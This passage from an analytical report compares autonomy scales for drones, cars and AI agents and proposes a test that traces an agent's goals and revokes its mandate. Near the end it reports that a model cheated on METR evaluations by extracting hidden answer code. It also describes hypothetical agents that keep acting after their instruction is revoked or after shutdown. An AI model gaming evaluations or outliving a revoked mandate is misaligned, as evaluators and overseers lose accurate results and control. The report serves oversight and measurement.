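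Of the 18 runs, seven produced projects, four carried out experiments on the agent's own behaviour, and seven produced philosophical writing about the agent's nature. What an agent did depended largely on the model. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Only xAI's Grok 4 did something different each time. In one run, o3 reviewed what it already knew about ant colonies, designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes, and wrote a program to test it. It then found four bugs in the program without being able to run it. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session.

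The consistency is less striking than it looks, because Szeider set the models' randomness at or close to zero. The prompt was also not neutral, since it described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which is a task of sorts.

A later paper, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), compared how people and five models chose their own goals in a task from cognitive science. People explored gradually and differed from each other. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. But Grok 4 behaved differently in each of its three runs, so an assessor can't count on learning an agent's likely goals from a single run. Varied behaviour also doesn't show that a system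 sets its own goals. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) notes that training methods which reward curiosity can produce diverse behaviour without a fixed task, but that an engineered signal, such as novelty, still defines what counts as progress.

In more ordinary settings, agents without a task mostly do nothing. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes public service scenarios in which ten models had files to read but no assignment.

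| | Open-ended prompt | Explicit task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that read the scenario's files | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Runs that produced something | 18.7%, including self-chosen tasks | 86.0% |

About 80 percent of the open-ended runs were idle, and in 32.4 percent the agent said it needed an instruction. Another prompt named the files but didn't say what to do with them, and the share of runs that produced anything stayed at 19 percent. More runs produced something when the agent had an explicit task, although half of the agents with one wrote their summaries without reading the material.

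Some of this passivity comes from text that developers wrote. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents that ran on OpenClaw and talked to people and each other on Discord. The agents initiated very little of their activity themselves. OpenClaw's default prompt included the line "You have no independent goals" and encouraged them to stay silent when idle. Changing the setup made the agents more active, but not enough to sustain themselves. Directly inviting agents to choose goals also prompts activity. When AI Village's staff told their agents to choose their own goals for a week, the agents made generative art, news digests and NASA bots, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025).

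On this evidence, an agent with no instruction is less worrying than an agent with a broad one. But a single line in the system prompt can change an agent's default behavior, so an assessor should read the system prompt as well as the user's request.

### Trace the goal, then revoke it

The two tests work better together than either does alone. An assessor can apply them in five steps:

1. From the logs, list the consequential actions and the subgoal directly behind each one.
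2. Follow each subgoal upwards, one layer at a time, to the instruction it serves. Include system prompts, saved notes and messages from other agents.
3. Name a plausible subgoal that the instruction excludes. If there is none, record the model as the origin.
4. Check that no layer has more authority than the one above it. Ferreira's rule is that authority can shrink along a chain of delegation but cannot grow, so a programmer who may not delete backups cannot pass that power to an agent, nor the agent to a helper.
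5. On a test copy, revoke the instruction in the middle of a run and check that every subgoal under it stops.

The last step has to revoke the agent's mandate rather than shut the agent down. Ferreira distinguishes revoking a mandate, which ends the agent's authority to act for someone, from a shutdown, which ends its operation altogether. Different parties may hold these powers, as when a vendor runs an agent for a customer. To test the mail agent, the owner could withdraw permission to answer suppliers and leave everything else in place. The agent should then stop answering suppliers but keep answering colleagues. If it has copied the old instruction into its notes, it may keep answering suppliers, and switching the agent off would not reveal this.

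| System | Who set the main goal | Who sets the subgoals | Does revoking the goal stop the pursuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The resident | There are none | Yes |
| Landmine | The soldier | There are none | Only if someone finds and disarms it |
| Driverless taxi | The passenger | The driving software | Yes, once the car can stop safely |
| Coding agent | The programmer | The model | Yes, if its helpers stop too |
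| Mail agent | The owner | The model | Yes, if no copy of the instruction survives in its notes |

The assessor should wait long enough to see delayed effects, which for the mail agent means at least one more tick of its clock. The test must also cover anything the agent has handed to others. In the imagined kidnapping from the 2023 argument, the group could shut the machine down, which would pass most tests of human control. But the shutdown did not stop the contractors the agent had already hired.

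## Compare with the drone autonomy scales

Engineers have graded the autonomy of unmanned vehicles since the 1970s, usually with a numbered scale. The scales measure different things, so the same drone can rank near the top of one and in the middle of another. Numbered levels still appeal to people who write rules, because a rule can become stricter from, for example, level 6 upwards.

### Who proposes, who approves and who acts

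Many of the scales descend from a report on undersea robots, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which listed ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Its table filled three pages, and most later authors use a shortened version like this one.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person decides and acts |
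| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports to the person |
| 8 | Acts, then reports if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if it judges that it should |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

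For a rule, the most important step is from level 5 to level 6, because a level 5 system does nothing if the person doesn't answer, while a level 6 system goes ahead.

Sheridan and Verplank preferred to add modest computer aids to machines that people steered, and they did not present level 10 as a target. They wrote that nobody yet had completely autonomous undersea robots or understood how to build them. In 2000 Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

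The scale fails the coverage test if it is the only measure a rule uses. A thermostat turns on the heater without asking or reporting, so both it and a landmine belong near the top of the scale. A single grade is also a poor fit for a machine that makes several kinds of decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split automation into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone might gather and analyse images entirely by itself but need approval before it changes course.

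### The Air Force's ladder

In 2002, a team at the US Air Force Research Laboratory set out to measure autonomy in drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Bruce Clough, who wrote up the work, distinguished automatic systems from autonomous ones. An autopilot is automatic because it follows a plan exactly as programmed, while an autonomous guidance system can decide on an action without outside influence.

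The laboratory's Autonomous Control Levels run from 0, a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10, a fully autonomous one. At level 1 the aircraft follows a preset plan, and at level 4 it adapts to faults and events during the flight. Levels 5 and 6 add coordination and cooperation with other aircraft, and levels 7 to 9 measure its awareness of the battlefield.

The upper half of the ladder therefore measures the difficulty of the military tasks an aircraft can do, as well as how little help it needs. A delivery drone could hardly climb past level 6, no matter how rarely a person intervened. A NASA programme for high-altitude, long-endurance aircraft decided that the ladder had too many levels, with distinctions too subtle for science flights.

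### Three axes instead of one

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored a framework that separates difficulty from independence. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe three axes, which users can score from 0 to 10:

- mission complexity, such as how much planning and teamwork the task needs
- environmental complexity, such as obstacles, weather and radio interference
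- human independence, meaning how much the machine does without people

They use the example of a washing machine to explain the need for three axes. It runs without human help during a wash but isn't highly autonomous in any useful sense.

One measure of the environment is the "solution ratio", the number of moves available to the machine divided by the number that serve its task. In the middle of a flat field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If a drone between two houses can go in eight directions and only two are safe, the ratio is 4. A railway and a tunnel through rubble can both score 1, because each offers a single correct path. Huang and colleagues therefore add a separate grade for how hard the path is to follow.

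In ALFUS, human independence includes the share of the mission during which people intervene and the layer at which they give orders. The layers run from assigning a whole mission, through goals, tasks and routes, down to moving individual servos. Recording the layer of each order is close to tracing the layers of a goal, and it is where ALFUS overlaps most with the control profile. But ALFUS defines autonomy as achieving goals "as assigned", so it has no obvious place for a machine that sets its own mission. Its "robotic initiation" metric measures whether the machine can start communication with the right people, so it doesn't test the trigger, despite its name.

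The working group thought a single combined number would probably be too simple. In its examples, a machine that scores 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence has the same total as one that scores 2, 5 and 8 or one that scores 7, 2 and 6. The second does a simple job almost alone, and the third does a hard job in easy surroundings. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) also calls for standard terms for unmanned maritime systems that account for human interaction, task complexity and the operating environment.

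### What civil aviation counts as autonomous

Civil regulators mostly grade separate functions, or ask a single yes-or-no question about the pilot. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities, published a method for assessing the automation of individual functions, with levels from 0 (manual operation) to 5 (full automation) (JARUS, 2023). According to EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, the group did so because the word "autonomy" had caused so much confusion.

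The EU's 2019 drone regulation, which Britain kept in its own law, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. A drone that flies a programmed route while a pilot can take over is only automatic. The lowest-risk category of flights, which needs no prior authorization, allows automatic drones but not autonomous ones. The Pentagon's directive instead classifies a weapon that fires without approval as autonomous even if a person can stop it.

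Guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency excludes from autonomous flight any period when the pilot has lost the connection or the drone is following an emergency procedure. Otherwise, a radio failure would seem to turn an automatic flight into an autonomous one.

These schemes rarely mention what starts an action. One place they do is the definition of "automatic" in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (2024), which covers predefined processes that don't need the crew to initiate them or intervene. The definition does not distinguish between processes started by a clock and those started by an event.

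### One delivery drone on every scale

Suppose a drone carries medicine across a suburb from a depot to a clinic at nine each morning, under the clinic's standing order. It plans its route, steers around obstacles and reports what it does. A supervisor who oversees several drones spends about a tenth of each flight on this one and can order it to return.

The table places the drone on each scale, with its control profile underneath. In the second version, the clinic is in a crowded city centre with gusty winds. In the third, a model at the depot sends the drone whenever it estimates that the clinic is running low on supplies.

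| | Suburb, nine each morning | City centre, nine each morning | Suburb, when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, for steering | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Autonomous Control Levels | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ALFUS: mission, environment, independence | 4, 4, 7 | 4, 7, 7 | 4, 4, 7 |
| JARUS, for navigation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| EU drone regulation | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Loop | Closed | Closed | Closed |
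| Trigger | Clock | Clock | Event, judged by the model |
| Goal origin | The clinic | The clinic | The clinic for the standing order, the model for each flight |

Another assessor could reasonably move some of these placements by a level. A 2019 industry scale, reproduced in RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, also runs from 0 to 5, but its level 3 describes a drone that flies a preloaded plan with the operator as a fallback. The same drone could be a 4 on the JARUS scale.

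The move to the city centre makes the flight much harder, but it changes only the ALFUS rating, not the control profile. The third change, which gives a model control over when the drone flies, shows up only in the profile. An assessor could capture part of that change by grading the decision to launch as well as the steering. But on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a timetable and a model would both get a 7 if they launched the drone and then reported it, even though a person can predict the timetable's launches years ahead.

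### Goals multiplied by uncertainties

A control theorist's measure of autonomy puts difficulty at the centre. Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals under a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all those goals, despite all those uncertainties, without outside intervention. Its level of autonomy is

L = M_G × M_U,

where M_G is a measure of the set of goals and M_U is a measure of the set of uncertainties. The first should reflect the number, importance and complexity of the goals, and the second the size, frequency and number of the uncertainties. Cruise control that copes with steeper hills has a higher level than one that doesn't, and so does cruise control that also keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

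The definition deliberately leaves out the means, including feedback. Antsaklis argues that engineers could use open-loop control if they knew a system and its disturbances perfectly. Feedback is one way to cope with what they don't know, so the loop question is about a method, while L measures what that method achieves.

Antsaklis gives no procedure for measuring a set of goals, and the choice of measure can change the ranking. In an invented example, drone A can do six kinds of task in winds of up to 6 metres per second, and drone B can do three kinds in winds of up to 10. One assessor measures uncertainty by wind speed. Another squares the speed, because the force of the wind on a drone grows roughly with the square of its speed.

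| | Tasks | Strongest wind (m/s) | L using wind speed | L using speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 6 | 6 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 6 × 36 = 216 |
| Drone B | 3 | 10 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 3 × 100 = 300 |

The first assessor ranks drone A as more autonomous, the second ranks drone B higher, and neither assessor is wrong. The ranking doesn't depend on the assessor only if one drone can do everything the other can, in every wind the other can handle. Antsaklis acknowledges that comparison becomes more complex when the goals differ.

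Even if a scale ranks systems in the right order, the distances between its scores may be unreliable. Antsaklis scores the levels used for self-driving cars in two ways, and the second-highest level gets 80 out of 100 on one calibration and 5 on the other. A rule that applied above a score of 50 would cover cars at that level under the first calibration but not under the second.

A second version of the formula, L = M_G / M_I, divides by the intervention a system needs. In Antsaklis's example, a simple thermostat needs a resident to change the setpoint at bedtime or when leaving the house. A smart one uses occupancy sensors to do this itself, so it has a higher level. In the control profile, the same change is a shift in goal origin from the resident to the program.

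The two versions agree only if needing less help always means coping with more uncertainty. That is plausible for two thermostats in the same house, but not for the washing machine, which needs no help because it faces so little uncertainty. The same is true of Antsaklis's own example of a driverless airport train, whose track removes almost all uncertainty. A landmine would also rate highly on the second formula, because it needs no intervention for decades.

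### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

By 2012 the US armed services had spent so much effort on competing scales that the Pentagon's advisers told them to stop. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) gave several reasons:

- Levels direct attention to the computer, when the results depend on how the computer and its operators work together.
- A vehicle performs many functions at once, and people may control some while the computer controls others, so it can be at several levels simultaneously.
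- The division of work changes during a mission, so no single level describes all of it.
- Planners had misread Sheridan's levels as a series of milestones, when they were a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment.

The board blamed this approach for brittle designs that needed extra staff when something unexpected happened. It recommended examining each design from three views instead. The first covers the people involved, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and which decisions each of them shares with a computer. The second covers how they share those decisions in each phase of a mission. The third covers what the design gives up, for instance whether a plan that is optimal in expected conditions leaves the system unable to cope with others.

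For the delivery drone, the second view would separate take-off, cruising, landing and a lost radio link. A supervisor might approve every landing in a busy street but leave cruising to software. A single rating of 7 would hide that approval, which may be the flight's most important safeguard.

The board was advising people who design and buy drones, and it wanted to get the armed forces to use more autonomy, partly by calming fears of uncontrolled machines. A regulator still has to draw a line somewhere. The three views describe a drone better, but they don't determine which side of that line it falls on. The objection about phases still applies to regulation, but a rule can meet it by covering a named function, as JARUS does, rather than a whole vehicle.

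The levels remained in use despite the board's advice, and critics continued to object to them. In *Coming to Terms*, an article in an aviation magazine, Newman (2020) called the phrase "levels of autonomy" unsound. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automated systems, doubt that such frameworks predict enough to guide design.

### Agreement and danger pull apart

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which independent assessors graded the same drones on these scales, so any ranking of the scales by how closely assessors would agree has to be based on how the scales work. The EU's question should produce the most agreement, because an assessor can order the drone home and see whether it returns. Its weakness is that a pilot who can intervene in theory may be too busy watching twenty other drones to do so. Assessors should also largely agree on the loop and trigger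 questions, since they can answer most of them from the drone's design.

ALFUS should do worse, because Huang and colleagues concede that evaluations of an operator's workload can be highly subjective, and they leave users to define the final levels. Their arithmetic is also open to disagreement. In one example, two metrics have scores of 6 and 8 and weights of 1 and 1.2, and they divide the weighted sum by the number of metrics to get 7.8. An ordinary weighted average, which divides by the total weight, gives 7.1. With the same weights, their method would give 11 for two metrics that both had the maximum score of 10.

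ALFUS seems the better guide to danger. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine can do. If the medicine drone's maker has shown only that it can handle an environment rated 4, the flight to the city centre, rated 7, leaves a gap of three points. This gap is a sensible warning that neither the control profile nor the EU's definition would provide. But the link between the gap and risk is a postulate, and the framework includes no test of it against accidents.

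The difficulty of flying somewhere is also different from the harm a crash there would cause. A packed stadium is easy to fly over on a calm day, but a crash there could injure many people. Civil regulators assess this risk separately from their definitions of autonomy. Under the JARUS risk assessment, which the EU and Britain both use for flights above the lowest-risk category, the operator considers the drone's size and speed, the people below and the aircraft nearby. Some of its thresholds are precise enough for two assessors with the same traffic data to agree on. For example, one test for unusually quiet airspace is that crewed aircraft come within 3,000 feet horizontally and 350 feet vertically of the drone less than once in a million flight hours.

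## Compare with the driving automation levels

The best-known scale of machine autonomy is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued it in 2014 as standard J3016. The current version is *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Like the ten levels for undersea robots, its six levels divide work between a person and a machine, but they cover only driving road vehicles.

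### The driving task, the fallback and the operating domain

J3016 calls this work the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) divides the task into operational and tactical functions. Operational functions are the small, constant changes in steering, braking and acceleration that keep a car in its lane and clear of others. Tactical functions include deciding whether and when to overtake. Choosing a destination and a route is outside the driving task, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide to the new UN rules by the software company Autocrypt. The levels therefore don't depend on who set the main goal.

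The scheme also defines the operating domain, in full the "operational design domain", as the set of conditions the designers built the system for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. If the system fails or the car leaves that domain, a person or the system itself must keep driving or bring the car to a safe stop. This response is called the fallback.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Fallback | Operating domain |
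|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

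SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) says the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 has been the hardest to understand, and that the 2021 revision tried to clarify it. At Level 3, the person in the driving seat may stop driving but must take over when the system signals them to. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over while the car stays in its domain. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last column.

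A level belongs to the feature that is switched on, so one car can be at Level 2 on a motorway, Level 4 in a car park and Level 0 when the driver does all the driving. This partly answers the Defense Science Board's complaint that one drone can be at several levels at once. J3016 also leaves out automatic emergency braking, because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. But an event triggers the braking without anyone's approval, so by the trigger question it would be one of the more autonomous features of an ordinary car.

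### Two cars with one control profile

Suppose a commuter drives to work in a car whose Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, while a Level 4 taxi carries a passenger along the same road.

| | Level 2 car | Level 4 taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Closed | Closed |
| How often it measures the road | Continuously | Continuously |
| Trigger | The driver switches it on | The passenger books a trip |
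| Goal origin | The driver chose the destination | The passenger chose the destination |
| Who must watch the road | The driver | The taxi's software |
| Who must take over | The driver, at once | The taxi's software |

The two cars have the same control profile. They might differ in who sets the subgoals if the commuter decides when to change lanes, but a Level 2 system that also chose its own lanes would match the taxi there too. Yet a commuter who falls asleep has broken the law, while the taxi passenger is allowed to sleep for the whole trip.

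The matching answers don't make the three control questions wrong, because the questions describe how the software works, and the software in the two cars may be similar. But the Level 2 car has a second controller, the driver, who watches the same road and corrects the steering when the software makes a mistake. This forms a separate closed loop around the same process. An assessor could try to capture this by drawing the system boundary around the car and driver together, but both cars would still get the same answer to the loop question, because it asks only whether there is a loop, not whether there is a backup.

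So a rule that relies on the control profile needs a fourth question about who must notice and who must take over when the system fails or meets something it can't handle. At Level 2 the driver must do both. At Level 3 the software must notice and a person must take over, and at Level 4 the software must do both. Unlike these driving systems, a landmine has no fallback.

The time allowed for taking over also matters. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 31 metres a second, so a Level 2 driver who takes a second and a half to react has travelled 47 metres before responding. If a Level 3 system gives its user ten seconds to take over, it must drive the next 313 metres by itself and handle whatever prompted the takeover request.

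The fallback question does well on the evidence test, since a manual or permit normally names the person who has the duty. It does less well on danger, because J3016 defines a role by what the design expects of someone, whatever that person actually does. A driver who has stopped watching the road is still the driver. In March 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported on two fatal crashes involving Level 2 systems. It blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review. The driver was the fallback in both cars, and neither driver prevented the crash. An assessor should therefore check whether the person with the duty can realistically carry it out.

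### Why a higher number isn't a better grade

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on driverless car safety, has criticized people for reading the level numbers as grades of safety or capability. The mistake is easy to make because scales from 0 to 5 are usually grades.

SAE International's committee wrote the driving automation levels to allocate roles. The levels are defined by the part that the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle each play in driving and in the fallback, not by how well each performs. A car that parks itself at walking pace in one garage, with nobody responsible for taking over, is therefore at a higher level (Level 4) than a car that can cross a continent while its driver watches (Level 2), although crossing a continent is far harder.

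The reply describes the standard correctly, but it doesn't help much with a law that becomes stricter or more lenient "from Level 4 upwards", because such a law uses the numbers as a ranking whatever the committee intended. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a research report that SAE itself published, describes another problem with the standard, a struggle to fit hybrid visions of driving automation into it.

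Levels that depend on expected roles also have trouble with the repackaging test. A manufacturer could take software good enough for Level 4, design the product around a driver who keeps watching, and sell it as Level 2. The software would be the same, but the driver would now be responsible for its mistakes. The UN expert group on weapons chose instead to count a weapon's capability, whatever its designers intended. The case for expected roles is stronger for cars, because a driver who knows they must keep watching may prevent a crash. A manufacturer could also do the reverse and sell a Level 2 system as self-driving. Britain's new law makes such misleading marketing an offence, according to Carrilho's summary on the website Net Zero Compare.

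### Britain asks who is watching

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) does without level numbers. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if two conditions hold:

- Its equipment controls its motion, and no individual does.
- No individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

The second condition is the first half of the fallback question. It excludes the commuter's Level 2 car and includes the taxi. If someone in the driving seat is reading a novel but could still grab the wheel, the car is autonomous under the British Act, but a comparable drone would be only automatic under EU rules.

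The government must then decide whether the vehicle can safely and legally travel autonomously, which may depend on the place and circumstances. Each authorization must specify the feature, where and in what circumstances it can be used, how a person switches it on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", meaning someone in the vehicle who could take control.

A feature with a user-in-charge may have to be able to issue a "transition demand", a warning that the user must take control by the end of a set period. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take over, but doesn't specify a number of seconds. The car must keep driving safely until the period ends, and must also cope safely if the user never responds.

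Criminal liability also depends on the transition period. The UK Parliament gave users-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. They lose this immunity when the transition period ends, so someone who ignores the warning to take over is then liable as a driver. But they keep it if the offence happened because the car didn't deal safely with their failure to respond. These rules are more precise than an automation level because they specify who is responsible before, during and after a handover.

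If nobody in the vehicle could take control, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. It is an offence to use a vehicle without either a person in position to take control or this licensed oversight. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. In June 2026, the part of the Act that sets up authorizations and licences was not yet in force, and Carrilho reports that the government is aiming for 2027.

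### The UN's two types of system

International rules reduce the levels to the same distinction. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved a global technical regulation that sorts automated driving features into two types. ADSF-1 features, roughly Level 3, need a "fallback user" who resumes control when asked, while ADSF-2 features, like Levels 4 and 5, don't. Autocrypt explains that an ADSF-1 system must check that the user is ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a controlled, safer state if the user doesn't respond. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposed clarification of the rules, says that both types must aim to stop in a safe place when the car leaves its operating domain.

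Separate UN rules cover driver assistance, and these do cite the levels. UNECE (2024), the UN commission that hosts the forum, treats assistance systems as Level 2 because they support a driver without replacing one. A system counts as Level 1 while it provides only steering or only speed control.

The new rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a car meets that standard, though they would agree on whether it needs a fallback user. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the regulation but objected that nobody has defined the human baseline or how to show that a car matches it. It also called a requirement that the system "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and cars can't stop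 instantly. According to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests.

The global version of the regulation binds no one until a country writes it into its own law, which in the United States means a long rulemaking. A parallel text, Regulation 185, would let participating countries recognize each other's approvals. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, Regulation 185 takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027.

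### American practice

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on driverless cars, though a bill to create one, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, was before Congress in the middle of that year. Some federal requirements still use J3016's categories. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, collects incident reports on automated driving systems separately from those on Level 2 assistance. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has asked for every operator of Level 4 commercial vehicles to be exempt from warning-light rules for five years.

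Other federal rules depend on whether a car has pedals and a steering wheel. Covington describes four NHTSA proposals from the first half of 2026, including one to exempt vehicles without manual controls from standards on windscreen wipers, since no driver needs to see out. Another would drop the requirement for a brake pedal or hand control but keep the required stopping distances. NHTSA noted that the brake standard doesn't address whether the brakes come on at the right moment. In control terms, the standard tests the equipment that carries out a command, so any test of the controller would have to come from another rule.

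States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing without a driver and another for deployment.

### Waymo and the freeway

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, operates at Level 4. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations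 of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt of the year.

Waymo has a strong safety record. According to its published analyses, its cars have about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

These facts are compatible. An average over a whole fleet's driving can hide a serious problem in a rare situation. As an invented example, suppose one mile in a thousand runs through a freeway construction zone, where the cars crash at ten times the human rate, and that they crash at 0.19 times the human rate everywhere else. For simplicity, let human drivers crash equally often in both places. The overall ratio is

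0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.19 ≈ 0.20.

Without the construction zones, the reduction in crashes would have been 81 percent instead of 80. That is a small difference in the total, but road workers in those zones would have good reason to care about it.

So a highly automated system can have a low rate of harm, and a rule that treated Level 4 as dangerous in itself would have kept a safer-than-average driver off the road. Level 4 is not proof of competence either, since the level was the same before and after the ban and did not reflect the problems in construction zones.

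The DMV changed the operating domain instead, by barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The cars may still use ordinary streets, as Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports, and the restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). The ban also depends on the fallback, because it covers only driverless operation. Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists, as EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports. The same car may therefore use the same freeway if a person is aboard to take over, even though its control profile, including its loops, trigger and destination, is unchanged.

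The case also shows the need to specify separately who must notice a problem. A fallback that starts only when the software signals a problem won't help if the software drives between the cones without detecting one. A specialist watching the road can catch that mistake, but a passenger with no duty to watch probably won't.

European rules similarly use the domain to decide how many cars a manufacturer may sell. Since 2022 the EU has limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. In March 2026 the European Commission began to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking, where cars travel at no more than 30 kilometres per hour inside a parking area. A parking feature and a city taxi can share a level, but a failure at low speed in a garage usually does less damage. The operating manual must also name the people responsible for each task needed to run the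 system safely.

A domain is only useful in a rule if someone can tell when the car has left it. California could have barred Waymo only from freeway construction zones, but that narrower ban would have depended on the cars recognizing the zones, and they had repeatedly driven into them. Freeways are on the map, but a construction zone may be too new to appear there.

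## Compare with the scales used for AI agents

People use "autonomy" for three properties of an AI agent: what the model could do without help (capability), what the product lets it do without asking (design), and what it actually does alone once people have it (use). For example, a model might be able to repair a large program unaided but run inside a coding agent that stops for approval before every command. A programmer who gets tired of approving commands might then turn the approvals off.

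### Time horizons

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified notation, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

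p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the horizon and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. As an invented example, let h be two hours and b be 1. The agent then has a 50 percent chance on a two-hour task, 80 percent on a half-hour task and 20 percent on an eight-hour task. A company that needs four successes in five should think of it as a half-hour agent.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

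Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The figures for 2026 are much less certain.

| Model | 50% horizon in hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
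| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 | |

The last three rows describe GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Long tasks are also scarce. In the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift each horizon by a factor of 2.3 either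 way. That would put the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol between 5 and 26 hours, so it would be unclear whether a rule that applied from eight hours upwards covered this model.

Equal ratios of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

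In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) try to measure more than performance on tasks that a program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended work. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore be far ahead on coding and still lack the judgment that an unsupervised agent needs.

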